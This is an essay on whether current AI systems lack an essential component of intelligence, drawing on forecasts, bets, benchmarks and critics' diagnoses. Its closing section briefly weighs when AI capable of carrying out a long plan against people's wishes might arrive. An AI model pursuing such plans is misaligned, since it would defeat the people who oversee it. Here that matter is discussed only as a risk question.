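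Mitchell's cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. His owner was honest, and Hans often got the answer right for other questioners too. But when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answer, and with others Hans couldn't see, the horse failed. Hans had been watching for tiny, unconscious movements that people made when he reached the right number.

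Giving the horse more of the usual sums would only have added to his reputation. Pfungst found the explanation by asking how else Hans might be succeeding and then testing him with that possibility removed. The disguised block puzzles tested language models in the same way, and the best models of 2026 still solved most of them. Mitchell's approach therefore checks whether a success reflects the ability it seems to show, without assuming that AI will fail.

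### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, tries to define understanding in a way that depends on process but doesn't favour humans. On this definition, a system understands some property of a thing if it meets three conditions:

- It has an internal model that captures real regularities in the thing.
- Stable links connect the parts of that model to the thing itself.
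- The model supports reliable predictions about the property.

Freeborn follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in counting a regularity as real if a description of it is shorter than a list of all the data and predicts data much better than chance. Block's machine fails this test because it is only a list. Understanding also comes in degrees, depending on how compact the internal model is and how widely it works.

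Freeborn accepts that neural networks fit curves. In one demonstration, a small network learned the shape of a landscape by joining many flat pieces, much as a dome can be built from flat panels. It had 697 adjustable numbers and trained on 262,144 points, so it couldn't have stored each point. Freeborn thinks a system can both fit a curve to something and understand it, provided the curve captures the thing's real structure.

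He argues that deep networks often do understand things in this sense, but in a fractured way. Their internal variables don't match the natural ones, and their skill consists of many pieces that work locally rather than a few principles that work everywhere. This would explain how a model can solve a very hard problem and then fail at an easy one. It also fits the orbit network, which predicted planets' paths almost perfectly but had no usable representation of force.

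Freeborn's paper is mainly about networks simpler than language models. He leaves two separate questions about language models for later work: whether they understand language, and whether this gives them an understanding of the world. He doesn't claim to capture what people ordinarily mean by "understanding". Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience can accept all of his evidence and still reject his conclusion.

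### Facts about machines and the meaning of a word

Many objections to machine intelligence combine a factual claim with a view about what the word should mean. The replies to the Nature comment, including those in the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), become clearer when we separate the two:

| Objection | What evidence can settle | What depends on the word |
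|---|---|---|
| Models have no goals of their own | Whether a system can choose and pursue sensible goals in a new situation | Whether something that only answers questions can be intelligent |
| Models need far more data than a child | How much data a system needs to learn a new skill | Whether slow learning makes the resulting skill less intelligent |
| Models have no body | Which mistakes about the physical world they make, and whether cameras and robots would cure them | Whether controlling a body is part of intelligence |
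| Models use far more energy than a brain | How much energy each uses for the same task | Whether efficiency is part of intelligence |

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, gives an example in which the two are mixed. Language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter says this is because judges are sometimes swayed by policy or politics but give only legal reasons in their opinions, so models trained on those opinions never learn the real reasons. Researchers could test this factual claim by giving a model better information about how judges decide. Another participant replied that not knowing something is ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. Leiter answered that the models are less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing. No experiment on legal cases could settle that part of the disagreement.

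One participant compares "intelligence" to "game", which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought nobody could define by a single shared feature. Suppose aliens arrive whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. Some people say it isn't a game, because it involves no choices or strategy, and others say it is, because the aliens do it for fun. More observation won't settle the disagreement, because everyone already knows what the aliens are doing. The participant concludes that "human intelligence" is incoherent. A more convincing reply in the discussion is that "intelligence" may be a cluster concept, which applies to anything with enough of a loose group of features, with no exact number required.

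People can still have good reasons to prefer one definition. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently systems learn, so his definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience. An employer deciding whether to hand over a task cares mostly about results. A hospital that expects unusual cases has more reason to care about how a system reaches its answers, because one that relies on shortcuts may fail on a patient unlike those in its training data.

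## How have the predictions of critics and believers fared?

People can usually agree on whether a machine did a particular thing by a particular date, even though they may never agree on what "intelligence" means. If current AI lacks something essential, there should be things it keeps failing to do. Critics who name those things in advance risk being wrong, and so do believers who predict when AI will do them.

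Readers can score a forecast about AI only if it specifies a task, a date and a kind of system. Hinton's remark in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything", which Marcus quotes in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), has no date, so no result could prove it wrong. "AI will not write a good novel by 2030" has a task and a date but doesn't specify the kind of system, so it is unclear whether a network with a search engine and a human editor would count. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is sceptical of AI hype, does better in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), where he grades dated predictions he made eight years earlier and includes a section on what he missed.

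### A wall with no date

Marcus's March 2022 essay in Nautilus is probably the best-known forecast that deep learning would stall. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", because models larger than GPT-3 had improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also pointed to a late 2021 contest based on NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural entries by three to one.

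Marcus gave no deadline and no task that would prove him wrong, so we can't judge the essay right or wrong as a whole. As a claim that neural networks were close to the limit of their reasoning, it now looks wrong. It has held up better as a claim that size alone would not be enough, since much of the later progress came from training models to write long chains of thought and giving them tools.

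Marcus wrote in the essay that hybrid AI, "not deep learning alone (nor symbols alone)", seemed the best way forward, though readers often remember it as a dismissal of neural networks. He counted AlphaGo as a hybrid, along with AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He did not say how much symbolic machinery a hybrid needs, or discuss networks that write their own symbolic programs. He also argued that most human knowledge, from recipes to history, exists in symbolic form and that pure deep learning would have to relearn it from scratch, but language models learned much of it from training on text.

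### Alexander's reply

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander accused critics of repeating the same cycle. In his account, someone releases an impressive model, a critic (usually Marcus) finds easy questions it gets wrong and says they require true intelligence, a bigger model answers them, and the critic finds new ones. In *My Bet*, Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 questions that Marcus had used against older models. It correctly answered five to seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed. In one question that the original GPT-3 had failed, someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice. The original model continued the story by having the person drink it and die, while the newer one had the person take a sip to check the taste. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 later solved 15 problems that GPT-3 had failed.

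Marcus answered that the newer models had only seen more text and still had no model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Ernest Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find plenty, so the result couldn't show which of them was right.

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander also questioned whether silly mistakes show that a model is missing a part. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right to GPT-3's 63%. A five-year-old isn't missing a part of the brain that adults have, and presumably uses the same abilities less well. A test of one child is weak evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact score.

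Alexander then published five predictions with probabilities. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, gave his own odds on the last two and accepted them as bets:

| Prediction | Alexander | Marcus | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, a language model is much better than those of 2022, and Marcus admits it | 97% | Broadly agreed | Met, judging by his praise for recent models |
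| By 2030, one makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague | Open |
| The first general AI descends from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Too vague | Open |
| It won't need people to add symbolic systems of the kind Marcus wants | 66% | 20% | Open |
| It won't need any other paradigm shift either | 40% | 10% | Open |

The last three have no date, and they depend on people agreeing that general AI has arrived and on what counts as a paradigm shift. Marcus said in advance that a language model would qualify if it were only one component of a larger architecture, with a memory for symbolic statements that it could write to and read from. Today's coding agents, which keep notes in files, come close. But the notes are mostly ordinary sentences, and the network decides what to write, so Alexander could reasonably dispute that they qualify.

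Marcus also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if "GPT-10", built just like GPT-3 but bigger, could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. Developers have since changed much more than the size, so he may never have to post the video, even if a model can do all of this.

### A fox wearing lipstick

Only one bet from this exchange has been settled, between Alexander and a reader called Vitor. Image generators in 2022 often included everything the user asked for but put it together wrongly, as DALL-E did with the beagle and the pink harness. Vitor thought fixing this was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a full artificial intelligence. Alexander bet $100 that by June 2025 a model would get at least three of five prompts right, with ten attempts at each. One prompt was for an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick.

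*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes how Alexander declared victory after three months. Professional evaluators at the data company Surge disagreed and gave the model one out of five. By January 2024 the best score was two. In June 2025, ChatGPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and the bet's judge, the writer Gwern, agreed that Alexander had won. Vitor conceded too, though *Open Thread 390* includes his complaint that Alexander had shifted the terms slightly. Some image models refused to draw people, so the two had agreed to accept robots instead.

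In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet as written, but not that AI had mastered combining parts into wholes. Alexander reported that 4o still failed when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. The bet's result shows that Vitor was wrong about what the five prompts required, but not that the models could handle descriptions of any length.

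### Bets on general intelligence

Marcus has made much more precise forecasts since the Nautilus essay. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on;
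- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description;
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed three tasks. Others added money, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) made the larger offer public in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk had not replied a week after the original letter. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three, which he called a clarification. This makes the bet harder for Musk to win, though it fits the idea of *general* intelligence.

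In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20 ÷ 22). In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave him only a 17% chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

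This bet is still open. Three of the ten tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make "Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", all with little or no human involvement. Brundage needs AI to succeed at one or more of these, because failing all three would leave it with at most seven. Mathematics may give him his best chance, since OpenAI's models have solved open problems from a single prompt, but the judges would have to decide whether a theorem counts as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery. The proof-translation task has already become easier. It originally covered arbitrary proofs, but now the AI has to translate 20 out of 20 papers whose background is in existing libraries or can quickly be traced back to them.

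Marcus also publishes predictions every year and scores them himself. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven of his main predictions for 2024 "pretty much right", with a possible exception for o3. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Many of these were about business, such as price wars and low profits. They are better evidence about the AI industry than about whether AI lacks an essential component, because a company can lose money on a system that reasons well.

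Marcus's main prediction for 2026 was that general AI would not arrive that year or the next. That has held so far by his definition, but not by that of Chen and colleagues, who think general AI is already here. He also expected people to look back on 2025 as the peak of an investment bubble. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported record revenue for the chipmaker Nvidia and an Amazon order for another two million of its chips. This suggests that spending did not peak in 2025, but Marcus had allowed for company valuations to rise before they fell. His predictions for 2026 did not include the year's biggest surprise, which was AI producing original mathematics. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on checkable answers would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and they have.

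### Too soon and too late

Believers have also made many mistakes, most often by expecting things too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled forecasts in August 2026, four of which had missed. However, the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which favours overconfident ones. One entry in *2025 in AI predictions* gives a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, a prediction that missed by only about nine months.

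Hinton's forecast about radiologists also went wrong, but because he reasoned from one task to a whole job, and radiologists do more than read scans. A Knowable Magazine article, which the Ledger summarised in August 2026, found that AI had transformed their work but not eliminated it. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

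Recently, forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. The night before the news of the Riemann proof broke, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years away from such a proof, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many of them don't update their numbers often, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but not close to 2026. After the news, the chance on one betting market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in a week, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

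Careful forecasts have missed in both directions too. *AI 2027* described a scenario of very fast progress, but the software company Apolo reports that its creators found measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they assumed. In January 2026, another forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. At those odds, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), it had done two of the easier tasks and probably a third. The forecaster judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead, though AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

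| Forecast | Wording | Due | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer "will be the world's chess champion" | 1968 | Wrong, it took until 1997 | Their 1958 paper |
| Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better" than radiologists | 2021 | Wrong about the job | Nautilus |
| Vitor, 2022 | Getting image prompts right "seems AI-complete to me" | June 2025 | Lost the bet | Alexander |
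| Marcus, 2022 | AI won't "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" | 2029 | Open | Marcus |
| Musk, 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly wrong | Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* |
| McLau, before 2025 | A model "solves a millennium prize math problem in 2025" (60%) | End of 2025 | Wrong, it happened in September 2026 | *2025 in AI predictions* |
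| Marcus, for 2025 | "No single system will solve more than 4" of the ten Brundage tasks | End of 2025 | Right, by his own count | Marcus |
| Planned Obsolescence, January 2026 | AI will "Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 IMO" (80%) | End of 2026 | Right, several systems got full marks in July | Planned Obsolescence |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s | None | Far too late, it came in November 2026 | Mowshowitz |

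Most of the believers' wrong predictions set deadlines that were too short. The critics were most accurate when they said that something would not happen within a year or two, and least accurate when they said that an advance required a new kind of machine.

### Moving the bar

Some critics chose a test instead of a date. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences like these:

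- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small.

In a Winograd schema such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the machine has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so counting which words tend to appear together shouldn't help. A solver seemed to need common sense about objects and containers. At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. By 2019, transformers trained on similar questions were scoring above 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Davis, Marcus and their colleagues accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had acquired common sense.

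Believers in AI see here what they call the AI effect, in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet". In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and it preferred writing poetry. Deep Blue went on to beat a grandmaster but, as Alexander points out, couldn't even play draughts.

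People who changed their minds about chess after Deep Blue may have been reasonable, because they had assumed that chess required general intelligence and learned that it didn't. Winograd schemas may also turn out not to require it. But a critic who drops a test after a machine passes it should admit that the earlier prediction failed and choose the next test in advance, because otherwise no result could count against the critic's view.

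Believers sometimes make the test easier instead. Alexander accepted a globe on a llama's tail as a bell. The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence had given AI a 20% chance of writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, and in August counted this as "beaten in spirit". Several people, however, doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper. Bets with outside judges prevent most of this, which is why Surge's verdict on the llama was more useful than Alexander's.

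### The same charge against symbolic AI

The complaint that AI lacks something essential is older than deep learning, and was first famously made about symbolic AI. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and later in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that explicit rules could not capture human intelligence, because people rely on bodily skills and a sense of what matters in a situation, which can't be written down as a list of facts. Today's critics often make a similar complaint about neural networks, but many of them recommend adding symbols, which Dreyfus thought were the problem.

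Dreyfus was right that symbolic AI would progress much more slowly than Simon and Newell expected. He was less reliable about particular tasks. He mocked the chess programs of the time, but lost to one in 1967.

Some early writers on AI safety also doubted neural networks. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised people who hoped that a brain-like network would become intelligent without its builders understanding how intelligence works. In 2023 he said that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected this technology to get. The approach he had criticised has produced highly capable models, even though developers still understand only a small part of what happens inside them.

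Chollet revised his expectations after o3, and Sutton has moved in the other direction. Zuckerman (2025) reports in *Govern or be governed* that Sutton apologised for doubting Marcus about scaling. Sutton and Marcus now agree that current language models are not enough, but Sutton still opposes adding symbolic parts by hand.

### What researchers expect

The survey that critics cite most often comes from a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), one of the field's main scientific societies. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. The phrase covers all current methods, not only language models. Because the question was about scaling up those methods, a respondent could answer "unlikely" and still expect neural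 networks to succeed after a few new ideas.

The survey's result on symbols is harder to interpret. According to The Decoder, 60% of respondents said that human-like reasoning would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the result more loosely, as support for a blend of neural and symbolic AI. A neural network with a calculator is such a blend, but it is hardly half symbolic. Even under the stricter version, it is unclear how to count a model that writes and runs its own Python programs.

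The sample was also small and mostly academic. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked at universities and 19% at companies. Probably few of them were training the largest models, although those who were would also have had a financial reason for optimism. The survey does show that many researchers besides Marcus doubted scaling in early 2025. But it came before reasoning models had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad or solved any famous open problem, and no survey of similar size appears to have repeated the questions since.

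## What do current systems still lack, and would symbols or new circuits supply it?

People who expect today's methods to fall short should be able to name things that AI systems still do badly. The most detailed inventory is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided human intelligence into ten abilities, following a theory behind many intelligence tests. They gave each ability 10 points and compared two OpenAI models with a well-educated adult:

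| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so further progress in mathematics couldn't have raised its total. The equal weights are arbitrary, and GPT-5 was more than a year old by December 2026. A low score shows where a model is weak, but not whether symbols, new circuits or more training would help.

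More recent evidence suggests that models need far more training data than people do, stop learning when training ends, become unreliable on long tasks, and do worse when results can't be checked automatically.

### Learning from few examples

A child learns a language from about 100 million words, by the higher of the estimates that Griffiths and colleagues use. Meta trained Llama 3, an open model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as much.

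LeCun argues that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

A training set of 30 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each, comes to 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, which is nearly the same as the amount of data a child takes in through sight. But what we see from one second to the next is far more repetitive than text, and children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so sight alone can't explain why children need so few words.

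Inheritance could be part of the explanation. But the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, far too few to specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution must have supplied mostly a way of learning and some rough wiring. This is the best reason to think a different learning algorithm or different circuits could close the gap, though engineers can't tell from it which ones would.

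Symbolic programs can already learn some rules from very little data. In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse points out that such a program can learn to transform text from about five examples, much as Microsoft Excel completes a column. But people must first supply the operations from which the program builds rules, just as AlexNot's designers gave their puzzle solver its pattern detectors. A trained language model can also pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, so its inefficiency lies mostly in its original training. Nobody has shown that built-in symbols would shorten that training much.

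### Learning after training

A model with frozen weights can use whatever is in its current text, and the software around it can save notes for later, but the network itself does not change, even after a year of work.

Symbols help with facts. If a model records in a database that a customer wants invoices in euros, it can retrieve that exact fact years later. Skills are harder to write down. A trainee surgeon who reads an expert's notes still needs practice, and a model that works from notes has to reinterpret them each time.

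Updating the weights during use would address the problem more directly, since that is how the model learned in the first place. But new training tends to damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. On one theory, the brain avoids this because the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex, stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly. Such a fast-learning network is a more plausible missing circuit than the fast route for eye movements, because it would add an ability that current models lack. Companies also have a practical reason to keep weights frozen. Otherwise, each customer would need a separate copy of the model, and what that copy had learned would be hard to transfer to a new version.

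It is less clear that continuous learning is essential to intelligence. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. The loss did limit what he could do so severely that he needed care for the rest of his life.

### Reliability over long work

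METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can finish by itself. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

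*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks at about five hours in January 2026. By March it was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer tasks and updated the measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal also notes that METR mostly had to estimate how long the new tasks would take people.

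The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same amount also doesn't always represent the same progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

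Agents do worse on the ordinary work of a research laboratory. OpenAI studied its own researchers' use of agents in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

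OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

If we put the midpoint of each October band into METR's curve, we get a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points are not much to base a curve on, but by Faisal's account the investor Ramez Naam arrived at the same 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long as these real-work horizons. Those extrapolations start from models' scores on a general index of capability, so Naam is not comparing the horizons with METR's own measurements. Some of the tasks employees assign may also be impossible for anyone.

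Symbolic machinery helps most with reliability, provided that software can recognise a mistake. Voting and exact bookkeeping enabled small models to complete a million moves of Tower of Hanoi, and proof checkers catch errors in mathematics. Deeper circuits would probably help less, because a model with a long chain of thought already has plenty of successive steps but needs more of them to be correct.

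### Work that nobody can check automatically

METR also gave models tasks that require judgement. One was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. A year earlier METR rated their work on the design task "clearly below the bar", and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

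Training explains much of this gap. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which software can easily calculate for a program that has to pass tests, but not for a research question that may take years to prove fruitful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

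OpenAI's figures don't fit this explanation perfectly. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Code is easier to test than most work, so ease of checking can't be the only factor. An agent may also need to know how a large existing system fits together.

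A symbolic checker would not help a model choose a research question, because nobody can write a formal definition of "worth knowing". People learn to judge this through years of feedback on their own work. If models have to learn it the same way, they may lack this judgement partly because they cannot keep learning.

### Does general intelligence have to be exact?

Researchers at Google DeepMind blame unreliable reasoning on the goal of training itself. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, distinguish two goals that a learner can have:

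- Statistical learning tries to make the average error small on inputs like those in training.
- Exact learning tries to make the largest error small over every possible input.

Addition shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a network adds ten-digit numbers correctly unless a carry starts in the last column and passes through all the others, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1. For that to happen, the last two digits must add up to at least 10 and every other pair must add up to exactly 9. With random digits, the chance is

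0.45 × 0.1^9 ≈ 1 in 2.2 billion

The network would be an excellent statistical learner, almost certainly scoring 100% on a test of a million random sums, but it would fail as an exact learner.

György and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose systems want exactness without admitting it. When users find a new kind of failure, developers add training data to cover it, and then users find another. A developer who can't know what people will ask needs a system that works for every well-formed question. The paper also proves that learning can fall short of exactness even for a very simple rule, which weights several yes-or-no inputs, adds up the weighted values and compares the total with a threshold. A statistical learner will pick up a shortcut instead of the rule unless someone tailors both the learner and the examples to the task, or supplies an enormous number of examples. The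 result covers transformers trained in the usual way.

The mathematics explains why high test scores don't guarantee correct reasoning. It gives weaker support to the claim in the paper's title that exact learning is essential for general intelligence, since people make mistakes in long additions and are still generally intelligent. Some of the evidence is also dated, such as GPT-4's 0.6% success rate on travel plans. György and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that newer models often fix reported failures, but doubted that the fixes were fundamental.

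A system can also avoid wrong answers without containing an exact learner. If a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, the model's mistakes take up time but don't reach the user. The system may still fail to find an answer, so it falls short of exact learning. This approach also requires someone to state the problem formally. György and colleagues give the example of inferring "my house has windows" from "all buildings have windows". A formal system can't do this unless someone has specified that a house is a building. For this reason, they want better learning algorithms rather than a return to hand-written rules.

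### Skalse's arguments against scaling

György and colleagues criticise how models learn, while Skalse's essay, written when GPT-3 was still a standard example, asks whether making them bigger is enough. Skalse collects objections without endorsing them all. Their target is an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that could predict the next word well enough could answer any question as well as a person, which would take general intelligence.
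2. Language models predict the next word better and better as they grow.
3. So a large enough language model will be generally intelligent.

One objection is that even GPT-1 predicted the next word more accurately than people do, and it was plainly not intelligent. Another is that the argument applies equally to a giant table that stores every text it has seen and looks up the most common next word. With unlimited text, the table would become as accurate as anyone liked, but nobody could ever build it. Skalse also compares scaling to building a ladder to the moon, since each rung brings the climber closer but the ladder can never get there. A method can do part of a job without being able to do the rest. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of simple questions, reach 45% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, but no one can get them to 99%.

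These are good objections to the idea that size alone is enough, and developers have in practice conceded the point by adding reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and tools. But the objections don't show that any particular addition, including symbols, is necessary.

Skalse's other arguments do. One repeats Fodor's case for a language of thought. Another is that neural networks resemble circuits, whereas intelligence needs something more like programs. "Circuit" here means fixed wiring without variables, so the complaint is about symbols, not depth. Skalse noted that transformers might be getting round this limitation, and Yang and colleagues later found good evidence that they do, in the form of heads that track a token's role in a pattern. Skalse also observed that GPT-3 could play decent chess but couldn't solve a small maze described in words, and took this as a sign of memorisation.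 GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games makes that harder to say of the latest models.

### Three other diagnoses

Several well-known critics of language models think the missing ingredient is neither symbols nor more depth.

Sutton thinks the missing piece is learning from experience. A language model learns mostly by imitating what people wrote, and in Sutton's view imitation gives it no goal in the world and no way to find out whether it was right. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts, throughout its life. Reinforcement learning has moved language models some way towards this, because they now learn from whether their own programs run and proofs hold. But they learn this way only during training, on tasks that developers chose. If Sutton is right, the gaps in continuous learning and in judgement should be the last to close.

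LeCun thinks current AI lacks a world model, which would let it plan by predicting the consequences of its actions. He wants networks to learn one largely from video, and to predict the important features of what comes next instead of every pixel. GPT-5's score of 4 out of 10 for vision fits this diagnosis, as does the network that predicted orbits without learning the forces behind them. He has also argued that a language model's errors must accumulate, since each token has some chance of being wrong. That argument assumes the model can't notice and correct its mistakes, but reasoning models often do.

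Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the brain's cortex runs a powerful general learning algorithm that language models lack. A model trained to imitate people can reproduce what they have already worked out, but Byrnes doubts that imitation can produce a system that keeps building new knowledge for months, as a person does in an unfamiliar field. The new mathematics of 2026 shows that models can go well beyond what people had worked out, at least over hours or days and where they can check each step. It doesn't show whether they could do so over years.

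Of these three, Byrnes comes closest to saying that AI needs different circuits. But Byrnes means a different rule for changing connections, which is a much bigger departure from current AI than adding a fast pathway.

### What a missing component would mean for risk

If AI lacks something essential, dangerous AI may be a long way off, because a system that can't learn on the job or work reliably for a week would have trouble carrying out a long plan against people's wishes. The title of Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, expresses confidence in this conclusion.

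In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander disputes the inference that if AI lacks an essential component, dangerous AI must be far off. The laboratories have had little reason to search hard for a new approach while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he argues, their researchers would all start searching at once and would probably find a new approach if one exists. The missing component would then delay dangerous AI only for as long as the search took, which might not be very long.

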